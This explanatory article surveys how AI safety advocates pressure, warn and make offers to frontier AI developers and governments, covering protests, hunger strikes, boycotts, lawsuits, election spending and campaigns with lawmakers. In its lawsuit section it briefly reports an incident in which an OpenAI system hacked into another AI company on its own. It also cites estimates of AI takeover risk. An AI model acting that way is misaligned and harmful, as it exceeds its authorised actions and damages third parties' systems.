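# How AI safety advocates try to influence companies and governments: pressure, public warning and attractive alternatives

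## What advocates want to change, and the routes open to them

AI safety advocates try to change how companies and governments develop advanced artificial intelligence because they think the technology could end in catastrophe. Their main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended. Developers may not discover the problem until the system has become more capable or gained more freedom to act. Many advocates fear this most in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They expect the danger to grow quickly once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors. Some also worry about misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to build a biological weapon.

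Campaigners use the word "ask" for a specific action they want a company or government to take. A small ask might be that developers publish their safety plans or protect employees who report problems. A much larger one comes from the volunteer campaign group PauseAI, which wants a worldwide halt to work on the most capable models until people know how to build them safely and under democratic control. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has an intermediate ask. Its researchers think superintelligence will come but want it delayed to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

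Policy organisations work closer to lawmaking. Those that 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* recommends to job-seekers include the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored a California safety law, and the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on their safety practices. Worried employees of AI companies also act as advocates. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees of rival developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The whole field is small. In *Best practices already exist*, an organiser who founded a training programme for the field guesses that the part doing advocacy is about a hundredth the size of the movement against climate change.

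Advocates have few companies to target, because a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, make most of the important decisions. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had about 6,600 positions between them, according to *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies*. These developers depend on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for training, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Advocates also approach legislatures, which can pass binding rules, and ministries, which write guidance, enforce laws and represent their countries in international bodies. The United States and China have the most direct power over developers. Other governments have some leverage if they control a large market, as the European Union does, or host a supplier, as the Netherlands does.

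### Why a worried developer may carry on

Several leaders of frontier AI developers emphasize the danger of their technology, whereas industries under attack from campaigners usually play it down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in the same month as that report.

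The usual explanation for why AI developers don't slow down is that they are racing each other. If two companies both slow down, both are safer. If only one does, it loses customers, staff and investors to the other, and the world is hardly safer because the other company carries on. Each may therefore do better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. "Pacing the Frontier" describes the same problem for countries as well as companies, with each under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

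The prisoner's dilemma may be too gloomy a model. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped, because it would then win. But a company that fears the outcome enough would rather stop if the others did, and races only because it cannot be sure they will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Its players mainly need proof of what the others are doing, rather than the penalties or rewards that would change what racing is worth to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's stated position fits the assurance game. According to Quartz (2026), the company argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab would only change who leads. It said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had done so.

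Critics answer that this argument is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into good guys and bad guys, although all of them are in the same race to the bottom. The critics have a point, since every developer that cites the pressure also adds to it. *The current bottleneck is political will* relays tentative estimates from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. These are one person's estimates, but they explain why so many advocates care more about coordination than about any single company's conduct.

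### Theories of change

A theory of change sets out the steps from an advocate's actions to the outcome they want, with the assumption behind each step. The term comes from the evaluation of social programmes. Carol Weiss, who popularised it in the 1990s, argued that such programmes are hard to evaluate because the people running them seldom spell out their assumptions. The table shows a common theory of change in AI advocacy.

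| Step | What must hold for the step to do its work |
|---|---|
| An advocate briefs a lawmaker | The lawmaker lacked information, and had not already weighed the danger and set it aside |
| The lawmaker makes a public statement | Speaking out commits the lawmaker to further action and draws in colleagues whose votes count |
| The legislature passes a bill | The provisions that matter survive industry lobbying and a possible veto |
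| An agency enforces the law | The agency has the staff, the access and the political backing to find and punish violations |
| The developer changes a decision about training | Complying costs less than the penalty, the change really reduces the danger, and no rival elsewhere cancels the gain |

The more assumptions a plan depends on, the less likely it is to work. If each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 17% of the time. Advocates can improve on those odds by briefing many lawmakers, or by asking for less if an assumption fails.

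80,000 Hours describes how advocates helped pass an AI safety law in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 that would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for certain harms. Advocacy groups helped pass it through the legislature against fierce industry opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it seven months after its introduction. A panel that Newsom set up then recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on that advice, limited it to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Frontier developers must now publish their safety protocols and report catastrophic incidents to the state. 80,000 Hours credits advocates with a crucial role, alongside elected officials and their staff. It gives no example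 of a developer training a model differently because of the law, which is the effect that matters most for safety and is hardest for outsiders to see.

In PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, volunteers protest, write to politicians and inform the public. As public awareness and support grow, politicians come to feel responsible, a small group of countries opens treaty negotiations, and others join. The plan also includes a shorter route through the chip supply, since the whole industry would have to stop if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML did. PauseAI describes the core problem as politicians' lack of information and emotional insight. Yet it concedes that politicians who did understand the risk might still refuse to slow AI in their own countries, for economic and strategic reasons. The step from understanding to action is therefore doubtful, and more information may not fix it.

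Developers have theories of change too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the one behind Anthropic, which Dario Amodei co-founded and runs. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, though the evidence for this is his own testimony. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits to a tension, because the method works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

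### Where advocates stand and how they behave

Advocates often speak of an inside game, which means working within or alongside an institution, and an outside game, which means pushing on it from outside. Both insiders and outsiders can be cooperative or confrontational. 80,000 Hours comes close to assuming that insiders cooperate and outsiders confront when it pairs "insider" strategies with the search for win-win solutions and "outsider" strategies with bold public messaging.

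Safety researchers at frontier developers can work cooperatively from the inside, and they have persuaded their employers to devote significant computing power to alignment research, as Transformer reported. Employees can also confront their companies. In 2026 hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging limits on military AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Because such employees are hard to replace, their dissent has more force than an outsider's.

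METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, works from outside the companies, by agreement with them. Outside evaluators can also work inside a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators from organisations such as METR the kind of access that employees have. Michael Trazzi took a more confrontational approach from outside in 2025, when he held a week-long hunger strike in front of Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that the way to apply pressure is to come every day and be annoying.

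### Pressure, public warning and offers

Pressure makes an institution worse off if it refuses what advocates ask. Methods include protest, bad publicity, lawsuits, boycotts, staff dissent and elections. Advocates who use pressure assume that the target can do what they want and will do it once refusing hurts enough. It helps that rival AI products are so alike that customers can easily switch, and that a lawsuit can force internal documents into the open even if the plaintiff loses, as *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies* points out. The race problem weakens pressure, because harming only one developer helps its competitors.

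Public warning means telling lawmakers, the press and the public openly how dangerous one thinks AI is, as the campaign group ControlAI does when it briefs British lawmakers. Advocates who take this route assume that people with power, or the voters behind them, would choose differently if they understood the danger. Warning can also work indirectly by widening the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme. Advocates worry most that warnings will polarise the issue, because if one party takes them up, the other may reject them for that reason alone.

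An offer is a proposal designed so that the institution gains, or loses little, by accepting it. The advocate has to work out why, "in their shoes, it would make sense", as an expert put it to 80,000 Hours. In an example from Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, a government that cares about growth could use AI to speed up vaccine development, which would also help against engineered pathogens. More ambitious offers include a substitute kind of AI, meant to supply most of the benefits without the main danger. The institution remains free to accept only the parts of an offer that suit it. Critics fear safetywashing, in which a company presents work as safety work to gain approval while the risk stays much the same.

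### Tegmark's two camps

Some advocates think the deeper division is about the goal. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, divides the community into two camps. Camp A believes that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so its own company or country should build it first. Camp B believes that nobody should race to build it, because the result could be uncontrollable and lead to tyranny or extinction. Tegmark adds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines.

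Tegmark cites two public statements as evidence. In 2023 members of both camps, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. The second statement, in 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be built safely and the public wants it. Tegmark invited the heads of all the US frontier developers to sign, and none did. Not signing is weak evidence of wanting to race, though. An OpenAI employee replied that nobody has an agreed definition of superintelligence and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Tegmark also reports that someone at a leading company wanted to sign but feared the professional consequences.

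Several readers objected that the division leaves them out. One wanted advocates to pursue global coordination while also investing in safety in case the race continues, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), by a self-described alignment pessimist, develops this point. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well if the race cannot be stopped. The post argues that a person can support both, and that because Plan 2 seems to receive far more money, an extra contribution to Plan 1 may do more good, even in the judgment of people who expect Plan 1 to fail. Other readers feared that asking people to pick a side would make them treat their opinions as identities. Tegmark's defenders thought the clarity was worth that risk, because an alliance that includes both people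 building superintelligence and people who want to prevent it hides the disagreement that matters.

The objection holds for people, who can put money and effort into both plans at once. It holds less well for a developer, which must either train the next model or hold back while no agreement exists, and the camps conflict on that choice. The link Tegmark drew between the camps and their policies has also weakened. By November 2026, Amodei still called a halt infeasible and undesirable, but he was proposing binding legislation and a slower pace.

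Sorting people into camps also does not show which methods work. If developers hold back from safety measures mainly because of the expense, cheaper measures and well-designed offers should help a lot. If they are unwilling, somebody has to make refusing worse for them or persuade them that the danger is real. Advocates also disagree about whether to ask for an immediate ban or for small steps that might pass this year, and about whether hunger strikers and blockaders make moderate groups look reasonable or disreputable. Company leaders began calling for a slower pace in 2026, and each camp has had a reason to claim credit for that.

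## Raising the cost of carrying on: protest, boycotts, lawsuits and elections

Advocates who favour pressure expect little from companies' goodwill. A frontier developer may publish a safety plan or set aside computing power for alignment research because its staff want it to and it can afford to. But pausing work on its best models would mean losing ground to rivals, and these advocates doubt that any company will do that voluntarily. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has argued that AI companies have little reason beyond benevolence to do what the safety movement asks. She wants developers to have to show that a model is safe before building it, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous.

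Elmore expects pressure to help cooperative groups too. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to study its models cannot push very hard. But if voters and lawmakers are angry, the developer needs a respected outsider to vouch for it, so the evaluator can ask for more.

Supporters of pressure also think friendly relations with AI companies have helped those companies grow. The blog Astral Codex Ten described the history in 2022. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. When OpenAI was founded, it presented itself as a protection against dangerous AI. Safety researchers who left OpenAI started Anthropic, and people convinced by its promise of caution supplied most of an early $580 million investment. All three companies became leaders in the AI race. Gains made quietly inside governments have also proved fragile. Transformer noted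 that Donald Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI and that the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act, though a later government could just as easily repeal a law won by protesters.

Their favourite precedent is the campaign against eggs from caged hens. Groups such as The Humane League have asked food companies to stop buying these eggs, often politely at first, then with petitions, protests and bad publicity if a company refused. Lewis Bollard, who oversaw farm animal welfare grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, counted about 3,000 new corporate welfare policies in the ten years to 2023. Almost 1,000 companies, 88% of those that had promised to go cage-free by the end of 2022, had done so. The 88% is a share of companies, not hens, and excludes pledges with later deadlines. Laws in Massachusetts and California against selling eggs from caged hens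 also deserve some of the credit, but in most places no court would have enforced the pledges.

The egg campaigners asked food companies to switch to cage-free eggs, which raises the cost of only one ingredient, by a low double-digit percentage, and is easy for anyone to check. Companies readily said they would "strive" for animal welfare, so campaigners held out for a named certification standard and a deadline. When they did not yet know which chicken breeds to ask for, they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier approved once it finished its research. An AI campaign could similarly ask developers to test every new frontier model on whatever benchmarks an agreed body chooses, and to publish the results. But a developer asked to pause cannot put an upper limit on what it might lose by falling behind, so the cage-free record is better evidence that small AI demands can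 succeed than that large ones can.

### Protest and hunger strikes

A protest puts pressure on executives by threatening their company's reputation with journalists, recruits, customers and investors. *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), by the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule, examined 342 protests against US corporations between 1962 and 1990. It compared each company's share price around the time of the protest with the price predicted from the wider market. The shares fell by roughly 0.4% to 1%, and fell further when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when the press covered it widely. For a company worth $2 trillion, a fall of half a percent is $10 billion, which looks like a lot of leverage for a few hundred protesters.

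Frontier developers are harder targets than that average suggests. King and Soule found that protests did less damage to companies that had already received heavy press coverage, presumably because investors had plenty of other information about them. Few companies get more coverage than Google or OpenAI. A warning about human extinction is also further from investors' usual concerns than a strike or an unsafe product. The study measured share prices, which can recover, and not how often the companies gave in.

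AI protests have been small. Elmore told a podcast that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Members of Stop AI, which opposes superintelligence altogether, have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence. OpenAI's visible response was tighter security, and people disagree about whether such episodes damage moderate organisations.

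In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days to demand that Anthropic pause its work on general AI until safety rules and regulation were in place. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, notes that the press covered the strike but that there was no report of Anthropic entering into any dialogue. Michael Trazzi made a more modest demand at Google DeepMind. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers agreed to do the same. Such a statement would have required almost nothing of DeepMind unless everyone else stopped too, and it might have reassured rivals that were afraid of slowing down alone. DeepMind made no such commitment while Trazzi was there.

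An earlier and much larger effort met the same response. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no developer paused. Pi and colleagues put the letter and Reichstadter's fast in their lowest category, for disputes that produced symbolic change or none. That rating fairly describes what the developers did, but it may undervalue the letter. The same study credits the letter with setting off discussions about regulation and safety audits, and a campaign that fails to move its target can still change the minds of people who later have power over that target.

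### Scorecards and broken promises

A scorecard threatens a company's standing relative to its competitors. Executives can dismiss a claim that the whole industry is reckless more easily than they can explain to a job candidate or a corporate customer why a rival got a better grade. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index asks a panel of experts to grade the major developers. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C-plus, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control superintelligence. In the winter edition, OpenAI rose from C to C-plus and Google DeepMind from C-minus to C, while Anthropic stayed at C-plus. These small changes could reflect better documentation or a change in the grading as easily as safer models.

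Scorecards are well suited to demands that a company can meet by publishing something. This also creates some risk of safetywashing, because a developer can raise its grade with a well-written policy that never requires it to delay a release.

Campaigners can also hold a company to its public promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers promised to assess the risks of their frontier models and be open about the results. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety document, which it published some weeks later. PauseAI gathered about 60 people outside DeepMind's London offices that June, and in August some 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The campaigners cannot take credit for the document, which appeared before the protest,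 but they could hope to influence what Google did at its next release.

Exposing a company's broken promise puts more pressure on it when the promise is legally binding. California's transparency law, SB 53, allows the state's attorney general to seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. That fine is trivial to large AI developers, but plaintiffs, journalists and legislators could use an official finding that a developer ignored its own safety protocol.

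### Boycotts by customers and refusals by staff

A consumer boycott threatens a company's sales. Early in 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, first because OpenAI's president had given money to a pro-Trump group and then because the company had agreed to supply the Pentagon. Enough people moved to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that it topped Apple's US app chart. OpenAI amended the agreement within days, though it was also facing criticism from its own staff and the press. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and nobody was asking OpenAI to train its models more slowly. Much of the business OpenAI lost went to another frontier developer, so a boycott like this can change how a company behaves without slowing the race between AI developers.

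Employees can withhold more from a company than customers can. In March 2018, Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 of them signed a petition demanding that Google withdraw, and several resigned. By June, Google had announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019, and it then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. This is one of the clearest successes for pressure on a major AI developer. The demand was specific, the contract had an end date, and Google could give it up without damaging its main business.

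Google's staff had no such success with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Hundreds of workers have signed letters and joined demonstrations. The contract bars the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott, and Pi and colleagues think this made the protests structurally ineffective. A company that expects staff protests can agree in advance to terms that stop it from giving in. The Maven victory did not last, since Google dropped the ban on weapons work from its principles in February 2025.

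### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can cost a developer money or end in a court order to change what it does. Authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to train its models, and in June 2025 a judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that using pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay at least $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement in the history of AI. It announced $13 billion of new investment the same month it filed the settlement. The case changed how Anthropic acquires books but had no visible effect on how quickly it trains models.

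Lawsuits over injuries to particular people have changed products. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024 after a final conversation with a chatbot, sued its maker, Character.AI, that October. Other families followed, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. A year later, before a court had decided any of the individual cases, Character.AI announced that it would stop offering open-ended chat to users under 18. The company was facing the families, the press and regulators at once, and age checks were a fairly inexpensive remedy.

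Frontier developers now face similar claims. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes a suit filed in March 2026 on behalf of a 49-year-old woman who blames long conversations with ChatGPT for a severe psychiatric illness. In a separate complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety and ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If such claims succeed, releasing a model hastily will become more expensive. But they give a developer less reason to worry about a model it has trained but not released, which may be more dangerous than the ones it has.

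In November 2026 the nonprofits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey whose firm also brought the March case against OpenAI, filed the complaint.

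The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five such practices, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. The nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, which could meet the law's requirement that private plaintiffs show they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under this law, so the developers risk a court order rather than a large payout.

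No defendant had filed a response, and no court had ruled, by the day after the filing. The case will be hard to win because no statute forbids building superintelligence, and a judge may well think that the legislature should decide whether to halt a whole industry. But the plaintiffs have better evidence than they would have had a few years ago. They can point to cyberattacks by AI systems, including an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own. They also quote the companies' own leaders on the danger, such as Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Using such remarks in court could make public warning harder for advocates, because executives may stop speaking candidly about the danger if their words are used as evidence.

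### How institutions answer a challenge

The difference between the Character.AI cases and the attempt to freeze development fits a wider pattern. In each of the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable institution. The disputes range from a school exam algorithm to facial recognition in a metro system, and the researchers drew them from an AI incident database, earlier academic studies and news reports. They sorted the institutions' responses into six types and suggested ways for challengers to prepare for them.

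| Response | Example from the study | How challengers can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada said its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions | Work out early who designed, bought and ran the system |
| Denying or playing down the harm | An official at an eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | Collect reports from many people, so that incidents no longer look isolated |
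| Restricting who can challenge, and how | Google signed a contract that prevents it from withdrawing service | Share tools and legal help, and bring cases jointly |
| Defending the system as the right choice | Boris Johnson called the exam algorithm "robust" | Argue about fair procedure as well as accuracy |
| Keeping the workings secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for disability budgets was a trade secret | Demand the right to an explanation |
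| Conceding a little, or slowly | Amazon appealed against a French fine and continued the monitoring of workers that had led to it | Keep watching, and keep pressing, after a win |

Institutions withdrew the system or feature in 16 of the 43 cases, while six cases led to symbolic change or none. These figures are not a success rate, because the researchers chose cases for their variety and relied on public records, which probably omit disputes that ended without attracting notice.

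The study is more useful for explaining why some efforts succeeded and others failed. People got results quickly when the harm was plain, someone was clearly to blame, and the institution had an easy alternative. When Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that left frontline doctors out of the first round of Covid vaccinations, it dropped the algorithm within days and had people make the decisions instead. Having some advantages did not make up for lacking another. European regulators repeatedly ruled against the facial recognition company Clearview AI and fined it a total of €95.7 million, but it had no assets in Europe and largely avoided paying.

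A demand to stop frontier development does badly on nearly all of these counts. The worst harm lies in the future, many companies would share the blame, and the developers have no cheap alternative to their main business. For cases like this, Pi and colleagues suggest building up evidence and procedural safeguards before demanding withdrawal. Incident reports like those SB 53 requires would help with the evidence. But this approach may take too long for advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years. One Idaho dispute over disability budgets was still unresolved after fourteen years, even though the plaintiffs had won.

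### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Elections put pressure on the people who write the rules. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. They can campaign against one politician to warn others. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent tens of millions of dollars to reward allies and punish critics. In August 2025 technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future with about $100 million to do the same for AI. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

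A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections, and Amodei personally gave $1 million. So the best-funded electoral effort for regulation depends heavily on a frontier developer. That doesn't necessarily make Public First insincere, but it is unlikely to campaign for the halt that Amodei opposes.

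The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2026. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to say what the industry gained from Bores's defeat. The spending might still deter other legislators from sponsoring AI bills.

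Both networks pulled back after that. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal records that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, slightly less than Stan's total for that race. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

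Leading the Future's candidate lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whom the winning Democrat had called "Data Center Darline". The side with crypto and AI money lost nine of a dozen competitive races decided by the morning after the vote, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These totals combine the two industries, so they cannot isolate the effect of AI money. Claims of high win rates also deserve suspicion because, as White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the super PACs never lost in the safe seats, where their candidates were always going to win.

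The midterms suggest that politicians fear a large fund less than they did in 2024. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Legislators who want to regulate AI may now feel safer in trying, though that will only become clear when the new Congress starts voting. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Democrats won back Congress in a strong year for the party, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, including those with support from Public First. A national swing explains these results better than voters' opinions about AI.

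### What the public can refuse

Sceptics of pressure point out that the public can't easily turn down most of what frontier developers sell, whereas food shoppers can buy different eggs. Much of the money in AI comes from businesses and programmers who have built their work around it, and many people use it inside a search engine, phone or office program without choosing to. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription may still use the same company's model at work.

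Studies of the US anti-abortion movement suggest that boycotts are more effective when they target everything one company sells than when they target one type of product from every company. By that reasoning, a conglomerate with hundreds of products, such as Google or Microsoft, would be more vulnerable to a boycott than a specialist such as Anthropic.

The public can also block the data centres that AI developers need. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents organised against a planned $1.5 billion data centre with help from a woman in Indiana who had defeated a similar project and shared her campaign materials. In October 2024 the town's board removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses, which ended the plan. Stan reports that in November 2026 voters across the United States rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

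Few protests or lawsuits by safety groups have achieved as much as those votes. But the residents of Peculiar were worried about land, the environment and secrecy, and developers can look for another town or country. Local opposition makes computing power more expensive for all developers but doesn't push any of them to be careful. Safety advocates who join these coalitions gain supporters but lose some control over the message. Transformer quotes Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist now in AI safety, who fears that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would swamp such an alliance.

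Another difficulty is that campaigns can take decades to change the law. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which quickly turned the public against a business deeply embedded in the economy. But Parliament took twenty years to ban the trade after the campaign's founding committee first met in 1787, and slavery itself was not fully abolished for about three more decades.

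### Whether hostility loses sympathetic staff

Astral Codex Ten argues that a shaming campaign would do the most harm to the companies most susceptible to shame. If cautious developers slowed down or lost staff, less careful ones would take the lead. Using invented dates, the essay asks whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to reach it in 2044. It adds that in a fight, safety researchers could lose their well-funded teams inside the companies, access to the latest models, and a hearing for ideas such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Ordinary AI researchers might also come to see safety advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as people out to destroy their way of life.

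The point about shame counts against tactics that single out one developer, as the hunger strikes and QuitGPT did. It applies less to a law or court order that covers every developer. The November lawsuit named five developers, including Meta, so a win would not give the lead to the least scrupulous American company, though it would not restrain Chinese ones.

Some insiders find certain tactics offensive. In one debate among safety advocates, an opponent of "nuisance lawsuits" warned that they would convince friendly employees that the movement was acting in bad faith. The reply was that a movement afraid to confront companies, in case their leaders stop talking to it, has already conceded that the companies hold the power. Neither side had any data. The record since then shows little sign of a general backlash. After three years of protests, open letters and fasts aimed at their employers,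 more than 1,200 AI workers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in 2026. There may still have been quieter losses, such as researchers who stopped returning activists' calls, but outsiders would find those hard to count. Campaigners can limit the risk by targeting decisions that many employees already dislike, as the Google staff who organised against Project Maven did.

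## Warning lawmakers and the public in plain terms

Gabriel Alfour devised the strategy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. He thinks most lawmakers have never decided whether to agree to what campaigners ask, whereas campaigners who rely on pressure assume that an institution understands their request and has decided to refuse it. He reports that most of the lawmakers ControlAI's staff meet had never heard of superintelligence, AI systems that improve themselves, or the argument that AI could drive humanity extinct.

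Alfour divides political work into four steps: getting a lawmaker's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and finding something they can do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest, because lawmakers already want to stay alive. It is harder to get a busy politician to sit through a briefing, and to think of a useful action for one member of a large parliament. In his view, most AI policy organisations act as if persuasion were the hard step, so they try to look respectable and avoid topics outside the Overton window. He also accuses the AI safety community of spending a decade inventing clever reasons not to speak plainly, partly because so many of its members have ties to AI companies.

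The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reached a similar position after many years of mainly technical research. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Soares has since toured with the book and spoken at a protest, and he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026.

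Soares thinks bluntness is worthwhile even if governments never agree to stop. He expects decision-makers who understand the danger to act more sensibly in many ways that nobody can list in advance. Governments that feared for their own citizens might, for example, sabotage each other's superintelligence projects without any treaty. He also worries that if experts on the danger sound cheerful, people will reasonably conclude that the experts have it under control.

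### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, is to draft policies that would prevent superintelligence, try to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, and ask each of them to take a public position. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), argues that awareness has to come first because countries will not make the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence until their leaders take it as seriously as nuclear war. He says informed governments could then ban it at home and form a coalition to enforce a ban abroad, with inspections and sanctions.

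ControlAI's plan in Britain has five stages, beginning with cold contact. The group had no connections in Parliament when it started approaching lawmakers in late 2024. Those who agreed to meet got a briefing on the risk of extinction and the policies that might prevent it. Alfour's favourite evidence is the one-sentence warning that company leaders and scientists signed in 2023, though he admits that it is getting old and that some signatories have since become less explicit.

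Next, the staff ask the lawmaker to sign a statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and urges Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement is easier to sign than ControlAI's aims might suggest, because it reports other people's opinion on extinction, the promise it cites comes from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, and it does not mention a ban.

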